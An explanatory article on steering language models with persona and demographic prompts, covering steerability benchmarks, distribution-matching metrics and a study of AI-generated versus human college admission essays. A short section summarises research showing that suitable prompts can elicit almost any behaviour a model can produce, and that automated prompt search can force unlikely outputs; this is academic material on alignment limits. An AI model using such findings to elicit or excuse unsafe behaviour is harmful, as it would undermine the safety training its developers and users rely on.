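# Steering language models with persona and demographic prompts: why it often fails, and what this means for high-stakes writing and selection

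## What it means to steer a language model toward a group of people

Persona prompting means telling a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to write or answer as a particular sort of person. When the description consists of group attributes such as sex, race, age or parents' education, it is called a demographic prompt (some papers say "identity" or "sociodemographic" prompt). A user only has to add a sentence or two before the task. It is harder to say whether the method works, partly because "works" can mean either that the prompt changed the output or that the output now resembles what the people it describes would write or say.

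Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2025), in *Poor Alignment and Steerability of Large Language Models*, used prompts of this kind to generate college application essays. In one prompt, a high-school student introduces herself ("I am a female. I am Asian. I live in Salinas, CA."), says that her parents have college degrees, and asks for an essay of 250 to 650 words. The researchers also sent the same request without the personal details. The model's response to that version is its default output.

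The pair of requests raises the questions of whom the model writes like by default and whether a prompt can change that. The first concerns alignment, which in this line of research means how closely a model's output matches that of a given group of people. (In AI safety the word usually covers much more, roughly whether a system does what its makers intend.) The second concerns steerability, or how far a user can move a model's behaviour toward a stated target. Prompting is only one way to steer a model. Retraining it or altering its internal activations generally has more effect, as Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, but most users have neither the computing power nor the access.

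Both questions depend on the target group, the real people whose behaviour the user wants the prompt to reproduce. For the student in Salinas, this might be Asian women, Californians, children of graduates, or only people who are all three. Narrower targets sound more faithful but are harder to check. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) used at most two attributes per profile because narrower profiles matched too few real people for comparison.

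The essay prompt also blurs a distinction that *One Persona, Many Cues* draws, so to speak, at the outset.

That paper, *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026), distinguishes prompting a model to take on a group's perspective from giving a chatbot cues about who its user is. A user who mentions that she is sixty hasn't asked the model to imitate sixty-year-olds, but its answers may change anyway. The student's prompt does some of both, because she describes herself and the model then writes in her name.

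### Where the default comes from

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents, which produces a base model. Given an admission essay question, a base model may write an essay or list more essay questions, since either is a plausible continuation. Developers then train the model on examples of good answers to instructions and on human judgments about which of several answers is better. This produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chatbots.

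The two training stages can affect the default output differently. A base model's habits come from its training text. Later training adds the preferences of the people who rated the answers and of the companies that instructed them. Lee and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training on human preferences pushed stories toward upbeat, uncontroversial content and made a model's repeated answers to one prompt more alike. So if a model doesn't sound like some group, its training text may include too little of that group's writing, or later training may have narrowed what the model tends to write. Comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model helps distinguish these causes.

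### Moving the output and reaching the group

In an invented example, half of all adults agree with a statement, and 55% of a particular group do. A model with no persona answers "agree" 50% of the time, and adding a demographic prompt raises this to 70%.

The prompt moved the model's answer in the right direction but too far, so the error grew from 5 points to 15. The model's answer was a better estimate of the group's opinion without the prompt. If the prompt had instead lowered the figure to 45%, it would have moved the answer slightly in the wrong direction and doubled the original error to 10 points.

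Responsiveness is how much the output changes when the prompt changes. It is 20 points in the first case and 5 in the second. Fidelity is how close the prompted output comes to data from the target group. *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) uses the word similarly, for the agreement between synthetic and human responses. A model needs some responsiveness to reach a group that its default misses, but past a certain point more responsiveness reduces fidelity. In the example, a shift toward the group helps only if it is smaller than twice the original gap, so a shift of more than 10 points leaves the output further from the group's data than it would be with no prompt.

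Group membership often explains little about what people think. In the US General Social Survey, political views account for about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that political views accounted for up to about 67% of the variation in a model's simulated answers.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* calls the simulated population a "caricature" of the real one. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found the same exaggeration. When they gave models each respondent's demographic profile, party and ideology, the gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times as large as the gap between real ones.

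Persona prompts can also move a model's answers in the wrong direction. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), personas aged 60 and over were the least supportive age group on one environmental question, at 32%. But real respondents of that age were slightly more supportive than people aged 19 to 29, by 53% to 49%.

Models exaggerate some differences between groups and understate or reverse others, so a user can't correct them by shrinking every prompted difference. Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, report for the Pew Research Center that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups. Wang and colleagues, however, found that their median model produced differences only about a fifth as large as the real ones. In their survey data, Black Americans were 20 points less likely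 than White Americans to say that reducing economic inequality should not be a federal priority. With race in the prompt, seven of eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other. On another question, about the government's responsibility for retirement income, Catholics and atheists differed by 34 points, and seven models reversed the order.

The choice of attribute probably explains some of this disagreement. The largest exaggerations above concern politics, while Wang and colleagues looked at fifteen demographic fields and also showed the models eight of each person's earlier answers. Whatever the explanation, no single correction factor will fix both kinds of error.

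Research on steerability doesn't always measure fidelity. Miehling and colleagues measure how far prompts can move a model's behaviour from its baseline, using steerability indices that involve no data from a real group. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measure the distance between what a user asked for and what the model produced, which they split into errors of magnitude and side effects. If a user wants a text to be harder to read and slightly longer, the model may make it far too hard, which is an error of magnitude. It may also make the text more formal, which is a side effect because the user didn't request it. Another side effect occurs when an applicant mentions her parents' education in the hope of a more natural voice and the model makes it the subject of her essay.

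### Averages, spread and the earth mover's distance

So far the target has been a single percentage. But people in a group disagree with one another, and a model can match their average without matching how their answers vary.

In an example from Occhipinti and colleagues, four men and four women rated how offensive a Reddit comment was on a five-point scale. Two men chose the second point and two the third. Two women chose the lowest point, one the middle and one the highest. If the scale is scored from 0 to 1, both groups average 0.375. A model that aimed only at the average would seem to represent both groups equally well, even though the men's ratings were close together and the women's were spread out. Eight raters are too few to prove anything about men and women in general, but they show that an average can hide disagreement within a group.

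The problem appeared early in research on simulated respondents. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) found in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* that ChatGPT personas looked remarkably like human respondents at the coarsest level of analysis, but the personas' answers varied too little. Bang and colleagues found that the spread of answers within each party was 0.41 to 0.91 times the human level. Researchers call it homogenization when generated texts or answers resemble one another more than people's do.

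To compare whole distributions, many researchers use the earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance. It treats one distribution as a pile of earth and asks how much work it takes to reshape the pile into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance moved. Here is an invented case with three answer options, one step apart:

| | Disagree | Neutral | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
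| Target group | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Model A | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Model B | 70% | 20% | 10% |

Turning Model A's answers into the group's means moving 30% of the total one step from "neutral" to "disagree" and another 30% one step to "agree", so the distance is 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.6. Model B needs only one move, 30% from "disagree" to "agree", but it covers two steps, so the distance is also 0.3 × 2 = 0.6.

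A shortcut for ordered scales is to add up each distribution from left to right, then sum the gaps between the running totals at every option but the last. For Model A the totals are 0.1 and 0.9, against 0.4 and 0.6 for the group, so both gaps are 0.3 and the distance is again 0.6. The largest possible distance on a three-point scale is 2, when one distribution is entirely "disagree" and the other entirely "agree". Occhipinti and colleagues divide the distance by this maximum and subtract the result from 1 to get a similarity score, where 1 is a perfect match. Both models here score 0.7.

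A measure that ignored the order of the options would rate Model B twice as close to the group as Model A, because B has only half as much probability in the wrong place. The earth mover's distance rates them equally because B's misplaced probability is at the wrong end of the scale and has farther to move. But Model A has exactly the right average and far too little spread, while Model B leans heavily toward disagreement, and a score of 0.6 doesn't distinguish between these errors.

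*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) tested persona prompts on a small model, phi-3, and compared its answers with those in the World Values Survey. The prompts brought the model's answers closer to the real ones for nine of ten groups. They also reduced the variety of the model's answers, which was already lower than people's. A study that measured only how close the answers were would have reported an improvement and missed the loss of variety.

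The most useful way to judge a prompt is the comparison Occhipinti and colleagues make. They score the default output and the prompted output against the same group's data, then subtract the default score from the prompted score. A positive result means the prompt moved the model toward the group it named, and a negative result means it moved the model away.

### Why people use these prompts

Some users who want help with personal writing give the model a few facts about themselves, hoping the result will sound like them. Some companies now survey AI instead of people, according to Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the state of polling, and Wang and colleagues describe market-research firms that sell synthetic panels built from real respondents' data. Researchers also use models to judge how polite or offensive a text is. People disagree on these judgments, partly along demographic lines, so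 a demographic prompt looks like a way to recover the views of a group that the model's default answers underrepresent.

A more principled motive for steering is pluralism. Developers commonly train models toward something like an average human preference, but advocates of pluralism in AI think models should be able to represent many groups and value systems. Miehling and colleagues present steerable models as one way to do this. The case for pluralism doesn't depend on prompting, so if demographic prompts turn out to produce caricatures, pluralists still have reason to look for a better method rather than settle for the average.

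The harm from an error depends on how people use the output. A company that misjudges a slogan's appeal to older customers can check its sales figures and try again. Writing and selection become high-stakes when the result helps decide whether someone gets a job or a university place, and that person has little chance to correct a mistake. A model that ranks applicants can also repeat the same bias across thousands of applications.

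College admission in the United States is an example. Many selective colleges practise holistic review. Admissions staff read an applicant's grades, courses, recommendations, activities and essays together and consider the applicant's circumstances, rather than ranking people by a formula. Applicants speak for themselves in the essay. Many write it for the Common Application, a form that numerous colleges accept, and choose from a set of questions about their experiences and background. The instructions that Lee and colleagues reproduce ask what readers should know about an applicant "apart from courses, grades, and test scores", and describe the essay as a chance to stand out "in your own voice".

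A model's default voice doesn't suit that task well, because thousands of other applicants can use it too. A demographic prompt is an obvious remedy to try, since earlier analyses that Lee and colleagues cite found strong demographic patterns in admission essays. But the essay's readers want to learn about one applicant. Even a prompt that perfectly reproduced the writing of Asian women from California would give the student in Salinas a group's voice rather than her own.

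## Benchmarks of how far a prompt moves a model

A demographic prompt can reproduce a group's writing only if prompts can change a model's output enough. Theorists have found that some prompts have enormous effects. Benchmark designers test instructions closer to those that users write, and they have found much smaller effects.

### Why a suitable prompt might exist

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt will bring it out almost every time. They were concerned with safety, because training against a bad behaviour may only make it rare. But the proof works for any trait that can be scored from −1 to +1, so it is also relevant to personas.

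The proof treats the model as a mixture of two components, A and B. Without a prompt, the model draws its text from A with a small probability, α, and from B otherwise. A must show the behaviour reliably, whatever text comes before. It must also be distinguishable from B, which means that in a text drawn from A, the log-probability of each further sentence must on average be higher under A than under B by at least β.

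Given these assumptions, a prompt works like evidence. Each sentence that sounds like A raises the odds that the next one will come from A as well. Suppose α is about two in a billion, so that log(1/α) is 20, and β is 10. Both figures lie within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models. A typical sentence from A multiplies A's odds by about 22,000 (e¹⁰). Two such sentences bring the odds to roughly even, and a third makes A the source almost every time. In general, the theorem guarantees success with a prompt of this many sentences:

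(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) / β

Here ε is how far the model's average score may fall short of the level assumed for A. The example needs 2.4 sentences when ε is 0.1.

A user can't just write those three sentences because the proof builds its prompt by sampling from component A, and nobody knows how to extract one component from a language model and sample from it. Wolf and colleagues had to fine-tune a separate model as a stand-in for their experiments. The equivalent for a persona would be to fill the prompt with text the target group had written. A prompt such as "I am Asian. I live in Salinas, CA." only describes the group, and the theorem doesn't cover descriptions.

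The distinguishability assumption is also easier to accept for rudeness than for demographics. Suppose a group wrote 5% of a model's training text, but its sentences differ so little from everyone else's that β is 0.01. The guarantee then requires a prompt of about 670 sentences, and if the group's sentences don't differ from everyone else's, there is no guarantee. Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only how close the average score is to A's, not whether the scores vary around that average as they should.

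*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) applies control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system into a desired state, to prompting. Miehling and colleagues cite it alongside the existence theorem as evidence that short prompts can have large effects. That evidence comes from the paper's experiments, whereas its theorem sets a limit on what prompts can do.

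In a single self-attention layer, the part of a model in which tokens (words or pieces of words) exchange information, the output combines a contribution from the prompt with a contribution from text that the user can't change. If the fixed text pushes the output too far in the wrong direction, a short prompt can't cancel the push. No prompt of k tokens can correct the layer's output if the misdirected part of the fixed text's contribution is larger than k × γ, where γ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the maximum size of the numerical vectors that represent the tokens. For example, if the misdirected part is 3 and γ is 0.5, no prompt of five tokens or fewer can work, and six may not be enough either.

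Bhargava and colleagues took short passages from Wikipedia and chose a target for the next token. A search algorithm then looked for a prompt of up to ten tokens that, placed before the passage, would make the target the model's top choice. It succeeded over 97% of the time when the target was the token that actually came next in the passage, and at least 85% of the time when the target was among the 75 tokens the model considered most likely. When the researchers drew targets evenly from the whole vocabulary, the success rate on the model Falcon-7B fell to 46%. Even so, prompts of four tokens or fewer sometimes made one of the least likely next tokens the most likely.

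That result shows control over only one token, and it came from an automated search that used access to the model's internals and could return prompts that made no sense. An admission essay is hundreds of words long, and a demographic prompt is supposed to shift the whole distribution of essays. Bhargava and colleagues list control over a model's output distribution as an open problem.

Ordinary users are much worse at finding effective prompts. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) distinguish what a model can produce from what people can get it to produce. They ran a user study with image generators and found steerability consistently poor. The study covered images rather than essays, but an applicant who types a few facts about herself faces the same difficulty, because she has no way to find the right prompt even if it exists.

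### From persona statements to a steerability index

Miehling and colleagues at IBM built a benchmark around prompts in plain English. They started from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic with a thousand short statements for each of 133 traits and opinions. Half the statements express the trait and half its opposite. For agreeableness, one statement is about treating people with kindness and another is about enjoying arguments. Each statement has a confidence score for its label, and the researchers kept 32 traits that had enough statements with high-confidence labels. For each direction of a trait, they set aside 100 statements for steering and 200 for measurement.

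The benchmark steers a model with a system prompt, the standing instruction it receives before the user's message. The prompt begins "You abide by the following principles:" and lists k statements, all on the same side of a trait. The number k is called the steering budget. The model is then shown a different statement about the same trait and asked whether it would say that. Its answer is whichever of "yes" and "no" it gives the higher probability. The questions include statements from both sides of the trait, so a model that tends to say yes doesn't automatically look agreeable.

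The answers make up the model's profile on that trait, which the researchers represent as a beta distribution. This is a curve over the interval from 0 to 1 that shows how likely the model is to answer in line with the trait. Its two parameters work as running tallies. A "yes" to a statement of the trait, or a "no" to its opposite, adds to one tally, and any other answer adds to the other. Each answer adds 2 × (c − 0.5), where c is the confidence in the statement's label, so a statement with a confidence of 0.95 adds 0.9 and one with a confidence of 0.5 adds nothing. The curve narrows as answers accumulate, and one-sided answers push it toward 0 or 1.

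Two extreme profiles mark the limits of movement. In the top profile every answer expresses the trait, and in the bottom profile every answer rejects it. The earth mover's distance from the model's unprompted profile to one of these extremes is its steering capacity in that direction, meaning the room it has left. The index for steering toward the trait is:

upward index = [W(base, top) − W(steered, top)] / W(top, bottom)

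W is the earth mover's distance. The downward index has the same form, with the distances in the numerator measured to the bottom profile.

In a simplified example, each curve is a single point, with the bottom at 0, the top at 1 and the unprompted model at 0.7. A prompt in favour of the trait raises the model to 0.8. Its distance from the top falls from 0.3 to 0.2, so the upward index is (0.3 − 0.2) / 1 = 0.1. A prompt against the trait lowers the model to 0.4. Its distance from the bottom falls from 0.7 to 0.4, so the downward index is 0.3. An index is negative when a prompt backfires. If the prompt in favour had lowered the model to 0.6, the upward index would have been −0.1.

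By these figures the model is three times as steerable downward as upward, but it had 0.7 of room below its starting point and only 0.3 above. It moved through 43% of the room below and a third of the room above, a much smaller difference. The index divides by the full range rather than by the steering capacity, so a model that starts at 0.98 can never score more than 0.02 upward, however closely it follows the prompt.

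### Skewed baselines and uneven movement

This matters because many baselines are close to an end of the scale. Miehling and colleagues tested six fairly small models, two each from Meta, IBM and Microsoft. Without steering, five of the six scored above 0.96 on agreeableness, and all six scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on "politically liberal". They also scored between 0.50 and 0.67 on "politically conservative", which Anthropic's dataset treats as a separate trait. This combination is odd for one persona and suggests that a model can endorse individual statements without having a coherent outlook.

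With a single steering statement, the average indices for personality traits were as follows:

| Model | Toward the trait | Away from the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Granite-7B | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Granite-13B | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Phi-3-medium | 0.23 | 0.45 |

(Miehling and colleagues print the downward figures with a minus sign, which marks the direction and doesn't mean that steering failed.)

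Every model moved farther away from the traits than toward them. Much of this asymmetry is probably because the baselines left less room to move up than down, though the researchers conclude that models resist steering more in some directions than in others. Llama-3-8B's baselines average about 0.75 across all 32 traits, which leaves three times as much room below as above. Its average indices, over slightly fewer traits, were 0.22 upward and 0.56 downward.

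The differences between models are harder to explain by a lack of room to move. IBM's Granite-7B had baselines averaging about 0.68, which left ample room in both directions, but one statement moved it by only 0.05 upward and 0.16 downward. More statements generally moved models farther, though they sometimes moved Phi-3-medium less. The more advanced models levelled off sooner. Miehling and colleagues suggest that these models infer the persona from very little text, which makes further statements redundant.

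The researchers also had Llama-3-8B answer some questions in its own words. When asked whether it often starts arguments, the unsteered model replied that it was a digital assistant and had no personal interactions. After they gave it one principle, about often ignoring other people's needs and happiness, it replied that it loved "to stir the pot". After two more similar principles, it said it enjoyed getting under people's skin.

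So one sentence is enough to transform the output. But the model produced a caricature, since plenty of people who ignore others' needs also avoid arguments. Miehling and colleagues note that they didn't study caricature. They also couldn't study how steering one trait affects others, because each statement in the data is labeled for only one trait. A prompt that made a model less agreeable might also make it express more conservative views or less interest in art, and the index would be the same either way.

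### Missing the target and moving sideways

Chang and colleagues designed their benchmark to catch such changes. The task is to rewrite texts, and formulas are used to measure four properties of each text: reading difficulty (from the length of sentences and words), formality (from the mix of parts of speech), variety of vocabulary, and length. Each property is scored from 0 to 1, a range that covers the middle 95% of the source texts. For reading difficulty, that range is US school grades 2.8 to 12.9. The four scores place each text at a point in a four-dimensional "goal-space", and a request to rewrite the text is a request to move that point.

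Call the original text z₀, the user's target z* and the model's output ẑ. The steering error is the straight-line distance between target and output, ‖z* − ẑ‖. To see what kind of error it is, the researchers split z* − ẑ into a part that runs along the requested direction and a part at right angles to it:

miscalibration = (size of the part along the requested direction) / ‖z* − z₀‖

orthogonality = (size of the part at right angles) / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

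Miscalibration measures the overshoot or undershoot relative to the size of the requested change. Orthogonality measures side effects as the unrequested movement relative to the total distance the text moved. It ranges from 0, when the text moved only along the requested line, to 1, when it moved only at right angles to that line.

For example, suppose a text is scored on reading difficulty and formality and starts at z₀ = (0.3, 0.5). The user wants it harder to read but no more formal, so the target is z* = (0.6, 0.5), a change from roughly grade 6 to grade 9. The model returns a text at (0.5, 0.7), which is at about grade 8 and noticeably more formal. It misses the target by 0.1 in difficulty and 0.2 in formality, so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.22. Miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.3 = 0.33, because a third of the requested change is missing. The text moved by 0.2 on each property,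 a total distance of 0.28. Orthogonality is 0.2 / 0.28 = 0.71, the unrequested change in formality divided by that distance.

Tests based on chat logs over-represent common requests, such as making a text longer and more formal, and under-represent rare ones, such as making it shorter and more formal. Chang and colleagues instead spread their sample evenly over the possible goals. They took 64 texts from news stories, Reddit posts, novels and television synopses and gave each one 32 targets, for a total of 2,048 requests. Each request named three properties to change, with "slightly" or "much" where appropriate, and told the model to leave everything else alone.

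Llama-3.3-70B, the newest Llama model in the test, had a median steering error of 0.452. Choosing the levels at random would have given 0.770. An error of 0.452 is roughly equivalent to missing the target by 0.23 on each of the four scales. On the reading difficulty scale, 0.23 is more than two school grades. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did slightly better, at 0.429.

Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 0.455 in the 70-billion-parameter version, and some of the remaining error is due to vague words like "slightly". Side effects hardly improved. Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest median orthogonality of any model, at 0.718, about the same as in the worked example.

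When the researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B for a harder text and didn't mention formality, it tended to make the text more formal as a side effect. Difficulty and formality often go together in real prose. The model's median error was 0.404 when a request moved both in the same direction and 0.535 when it moved them in opposite directions. This is a plausible mechanism for stereotyping too. If a model has learned that two features of writing tend to occur together, a prompt meant to change one will probably change the other too.

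### Attempts to remove the side effects

Chang and colleagues first tried better prompts on Llama-3.1-8B. They added specific editing advice, asked the model to plan its edits first, and tried leaving out the instruction to change nothing else. With the advice added and that instruction removed, median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444, but orthogonality stayed high under every prompt.

Best-of-N sampling, where the model makes N attempts and the researchers keep the one with the lowest steering error, worked better. With four attempts, the 8-billion-parameter model reached a median error of 0.404 and beat a single attempt by any other model, including GPT-4.1. So the model can produce better rewrites but seldom does. Further gains take many more attempts, though, since each doubling of N lowered the median error by at most 0.031. The method also requires a way to measure the distance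 to the target. A formula can measure reading difficulty, but an applicant who wants her essay to sound like the people she grew up with has no comparable measure.

Finally, they retrained Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for low steering error. The setting was easier, with only two properties (difficulty and formality) and one requested change at a time, so the results aren't comparable with the 0.452 above. The mean error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, well below the 0.210 the original model achieved with the best of 128 attempts.

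Mean orthogonality, however, rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. This was partly because the original model had returned the text unchanged in 13% of cases, which produces no side effects, and the retrained model stopped doing this. When the researchers rewarded the model only for avoiding side effects, orthogonality fell to 0.025, but miscalibration rose to 1.46, higher than the score of 1 it would have received for returning every text unchanged.

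Chang and colleagues also report that retraining helped the model control the two properties independently. The gap in orthogonality (lower is better) between requests that moved the properties in opposite directions and requests that moved them together shrank from 0.114 to 0.005. But it shrank mainly because the score for joint movements got worse, from 0.216 to 0.322, while the score for opposite movements improved only from 0.330 to 0.317. The end of the copying may account for some of the worsening.

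One of the paper's examples shows a weakness of measuring text by formula. When asked to make a news story less formal, the retrained model filled it with chatty phrases such as "totally getting roasted". These made the sentences longer, so the story's reading-difficulty score rose from grade 9.9 to grade 12.6. The benchmark recorded this rise as a side effect, although most people would probably find the chatty version easier to read.

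### Newer models and role prompts

The models in that benchmark date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models readily follow role prompts, at least when the role comes with a side to argue. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on dilemmas that set two values against each other. In one, a government proposes total data surveillance to prevent terrorism. The researchers asked for a neutral decision, the case a security official would make, and the case a civil-rights activist would make. Another model, GPT-4o, scored how strongly each response expressed a given value.

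In 93 of the 100 combinations of ten models and ten values, the supportive role scored higher than the neutral prompt and the opposing role scored lower. The two roles differed by an average of 2.46 points on a scale from 1 to 6.

That is a strong response, but the test only checks the order of the scores, so a model that portrayed every security official as a fanatic would still pass. Zhang and colleagues also told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to act as someone whose whole worldview follows from one supreme value. The chosen value became the model's top priority in all 20 trials, even when it was power, which the two models otherwise ranked ninth and tenth. Few real people have a single supreme value, so this tests whether a model follows instructions more than whether it can imitate people.

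Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (*VALUEFLOW*, 2026) told ten models, mostly from 2025, to answer as a person who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects something, and then measured how strongly the answers expressed that value. Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash moved a long way in both directions. Claude 4 Sonnet and Microsoft's Phi-4 moved little, especially when told to reject a value such as benevolence. As with Miehling and colleagues' traits, a value that was already strong by default, such as security, had little room to rise.

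When Kim and colleagues gave a model five values at once, the one marked "strongly values" largely determined the result. Values they told the model to reject mostly just weakened, and a value in tension with the dominant one could fall even when the prompt supported it. A demographic prompt with several attributes may have the same problem. If one attribute dominates, the output won't represent the people who have all of them.

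*Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) is more pessimistic about persona prompts than Zhang and colleagues' 93 out of 100 would suggest. It argues that training makes models good at being helpful, harmless assistants and bad at being anything else, so when a persona conflicts with the assistant's habits, the model often falls back on those habits. The two accounts are compatible if a prompt's success depends on whether there is such a conflict. An assistant can argue an activist's case while staying helpful and polite, but to play a persona who rejects benevolence, it has to stop being either. Models also differ in how easily they do this, since Llama-3-8B turned nasty after a single sentence.

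### Scores with no group to compare

Neither Miehling and colleagues' indices nor Chang and colleagues' measures use data from a real group. Even the persona statements in the IBM benchmark come from a dataset that Anthropic generated with a language model. The ends of the scale are hypothetical profiles in which every answer agrees, and almost no group of people is that uniform.

As a result, a higher index can mean a worse imitation. Suppose a real group would score 0.6 on the questions where the unprompted model scored 0.7. A prompt that matches the group exactly gets a downward index of 0.1, while one that overshoots to 0.4 gets 0.3. Someone who used the index to choose between the two prompts, or between two models, would choose the one that exaggerates how the group answers.

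Chang and colleagues' measures do penalize overshooting, because each request has a definite target. In principle, a researcher could measure essays by a real group and use the result as the target z* in the goal-space. That would take a large collection of the group's essays, and one point would still represent only their average. A demographic prompt also doesn't specify reading difficulty or formality. The model has to infer which properties distinguish the group's writing and by how much, which is harder than following an instruction to be slightly more formal.

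Kim and colleagues also compared models with real people, using OpinionQA, a set of American survey questions with the answers that different groups gave. They asked three models to predict each group's most common answer. When the prompt only named the group, the models were right 51% to 57% of the time. They then used 5% of the data to work out which values each group's answers expressed, and put that profile in the prompt instead. Accuracy rose to between 56% and 59%, so a description drawn from the group's own answers helped more than the group's name. More steerable models weren't always more accurate. GLM-4 had moved a long way in both directions in the steering tests and Qwen3 had moved only moderately, but both finished at 59.1%.

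## Real and generated admission essays compared applicant by applicant

To test whether a model writes like the people a prompt describes, researchers need real writing by those people. Lee and colleagues had 29,232 admission essays and knew each applicant's sex, race, home town and parents' education. They could put those details into a prompt, have a model answer the same essay question, and check whether including them brought its essay any closer to what real applicants had written.

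Applicants sent these essays to the engineering school of a selective American university before ChatGPT was widely used, so people almost certainly wrote them. A sample like this would be hard to collect now. Isley, Gaebler and Goel found in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) that most applicants to one public policy master's program in 2025 submitted at least one essay that was mainly AI-generated.

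### Three essays for each applicant

For each real essay, a model wrote two more in answer to the same question, one from the default prompt and one from a demographic prompt like the one for the student in Salinas. The demographic prompt included no grades, hobbies, family stories or writing samples, so the model had only four facts to distinguish applicants who had answered the same question.

Applicants choose which question to answer, so a fair comparison needs the model to answer the same one. Suppose first-generation applicants, whose parents don't have college degrees, wrote about obstacles more often than others did, while the model answered a random mix of questions. A difference in subject matter could look like a difference between people and models. Lee and colleagues matched the questions, and their demographic prompts described the people who wrote the real essays, so neither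 the choice of question nor the mix of applicants can explain their results.

They repeated the exercise with eight models from 2024, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. A January 2026 revision of the paper kept the first version's main figures.

### Turning essays into numbers

To compare this many essays, the researchers had to represent each one as a list of numbers. They did this in two ways.

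TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency", counts words but gives more weight to unusual ones. In its basic form, the score of a word in an essay is:

(times the word appears in the essay) × log(number of essays / number of essays containing the word)

In a collection of 1,000 essays, a word that appears in all of them has a TF-IDF score of zero, because the logarithm of 1,000/1,000 is 0. If "robotics" appears in only 10 essays, the natural logarithm of 1,000/10 is about 4.6, and an essay that uses the word three times scores about 13.8 for it. TF-IDF ignores word order and treats "mom" and "mother" as unrelated.

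The other method uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent text. Lee and colleagues used T5, a 2019 Google model that gives each token a vector partly reflecting the words around it. They then averaged all the token vectors in an essay, which is called mean pooling. If an essay had only three tokens, with the vectors (1, 3), (3, 5) and (5, 1), its embedding would be (3, 3). Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers. Averaging discards information about how an essay develops. It loses less when the token vectors within a text are close together, and *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) found that they tend to be closer in models trained specifically to represent whole texts than in the general models those come from.

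Once each essay is a list of numbers, a program can try to tell whether a person or a model wrote it. Lee and colleagues used logistic regression, one of the simplest methods for this. It learns a weight for each number in the list, multiplies each number by its weight, and adds the results to get a total, s. It then converts s into the probability that the essay was generated, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). For example, if "challenge" appears more often in generated essays than in human ones, the word gets a weight that raises this probability.

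They scored this classifier with F1, which combines two kinds of success. Precision is the share of essays labeled "generated" that really are generated, and recall is the share of all generated essays that the classifier finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a classifier sorts 100 generated and 100 human essays. It labels 90 as generated and is right about 80 of them. Its precision is 0.89 (80/90), its recall is 0.80 (80/100), and its F1 is 0.84. A perfect classifier would have an F1 of 1, but a useless one that labeled all 200 essays as generated would still have an F1 of 0.67, because its precision would be 0.5 and its recall 1.

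F1 shows how reliably a classifier can separate two sets of essays, but a small, consistent quirk could be enough for that. To measure how alike the essays are, the researchers used cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the results, and the denominator multiplies their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Vectors that point in the same direction score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

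### A visible change in the wrong place

The classifiers separated generated from human essays almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.998 using the T5 embeddings and 0.999 using TF-IDF. Both kinds of generated essay stood out from the real ones, whichever model wrote them.

The demographically prompted essays were harder to tell from the default ones, with F1 scores between 0.816 and 0.869. If precision and recall are equal, a classifier with an F1 of 0.816 misses about 18 of every 100 prompted essays, while one with an F1 of 0.998 misses about 2 of every 1,000 generated essays.

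So the prompt did change the text. It's perhaps surprising that the classifiers didn't do better on this comparison, because a program that counts words should be able to identify an essay that names Salinas or calls its narrator Asian. Many of the prompted essays probably contained no such clue, even though the prompt included the applicant's details.

The average similarities show how little the change helped:

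| Pair of essays | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Default and demographically prompted | 0.95 to 0.96 |
| Human and human | 0.88 to 0.89 |
| Generated and human | 0.85 to 0.86 |

The prompted and default essays both had a similarity of about 0.85 to 0.86 to the human essays. If the prompts had worked, the prompted essays would have been noticeably closer, perhaps at 0.87 or 0.88. The models showed some responsiveness but almost no gain in fidelity. Homogenization also persisted, since a prompted essay was still much more like a default essay than one applicant's essay was like another's.

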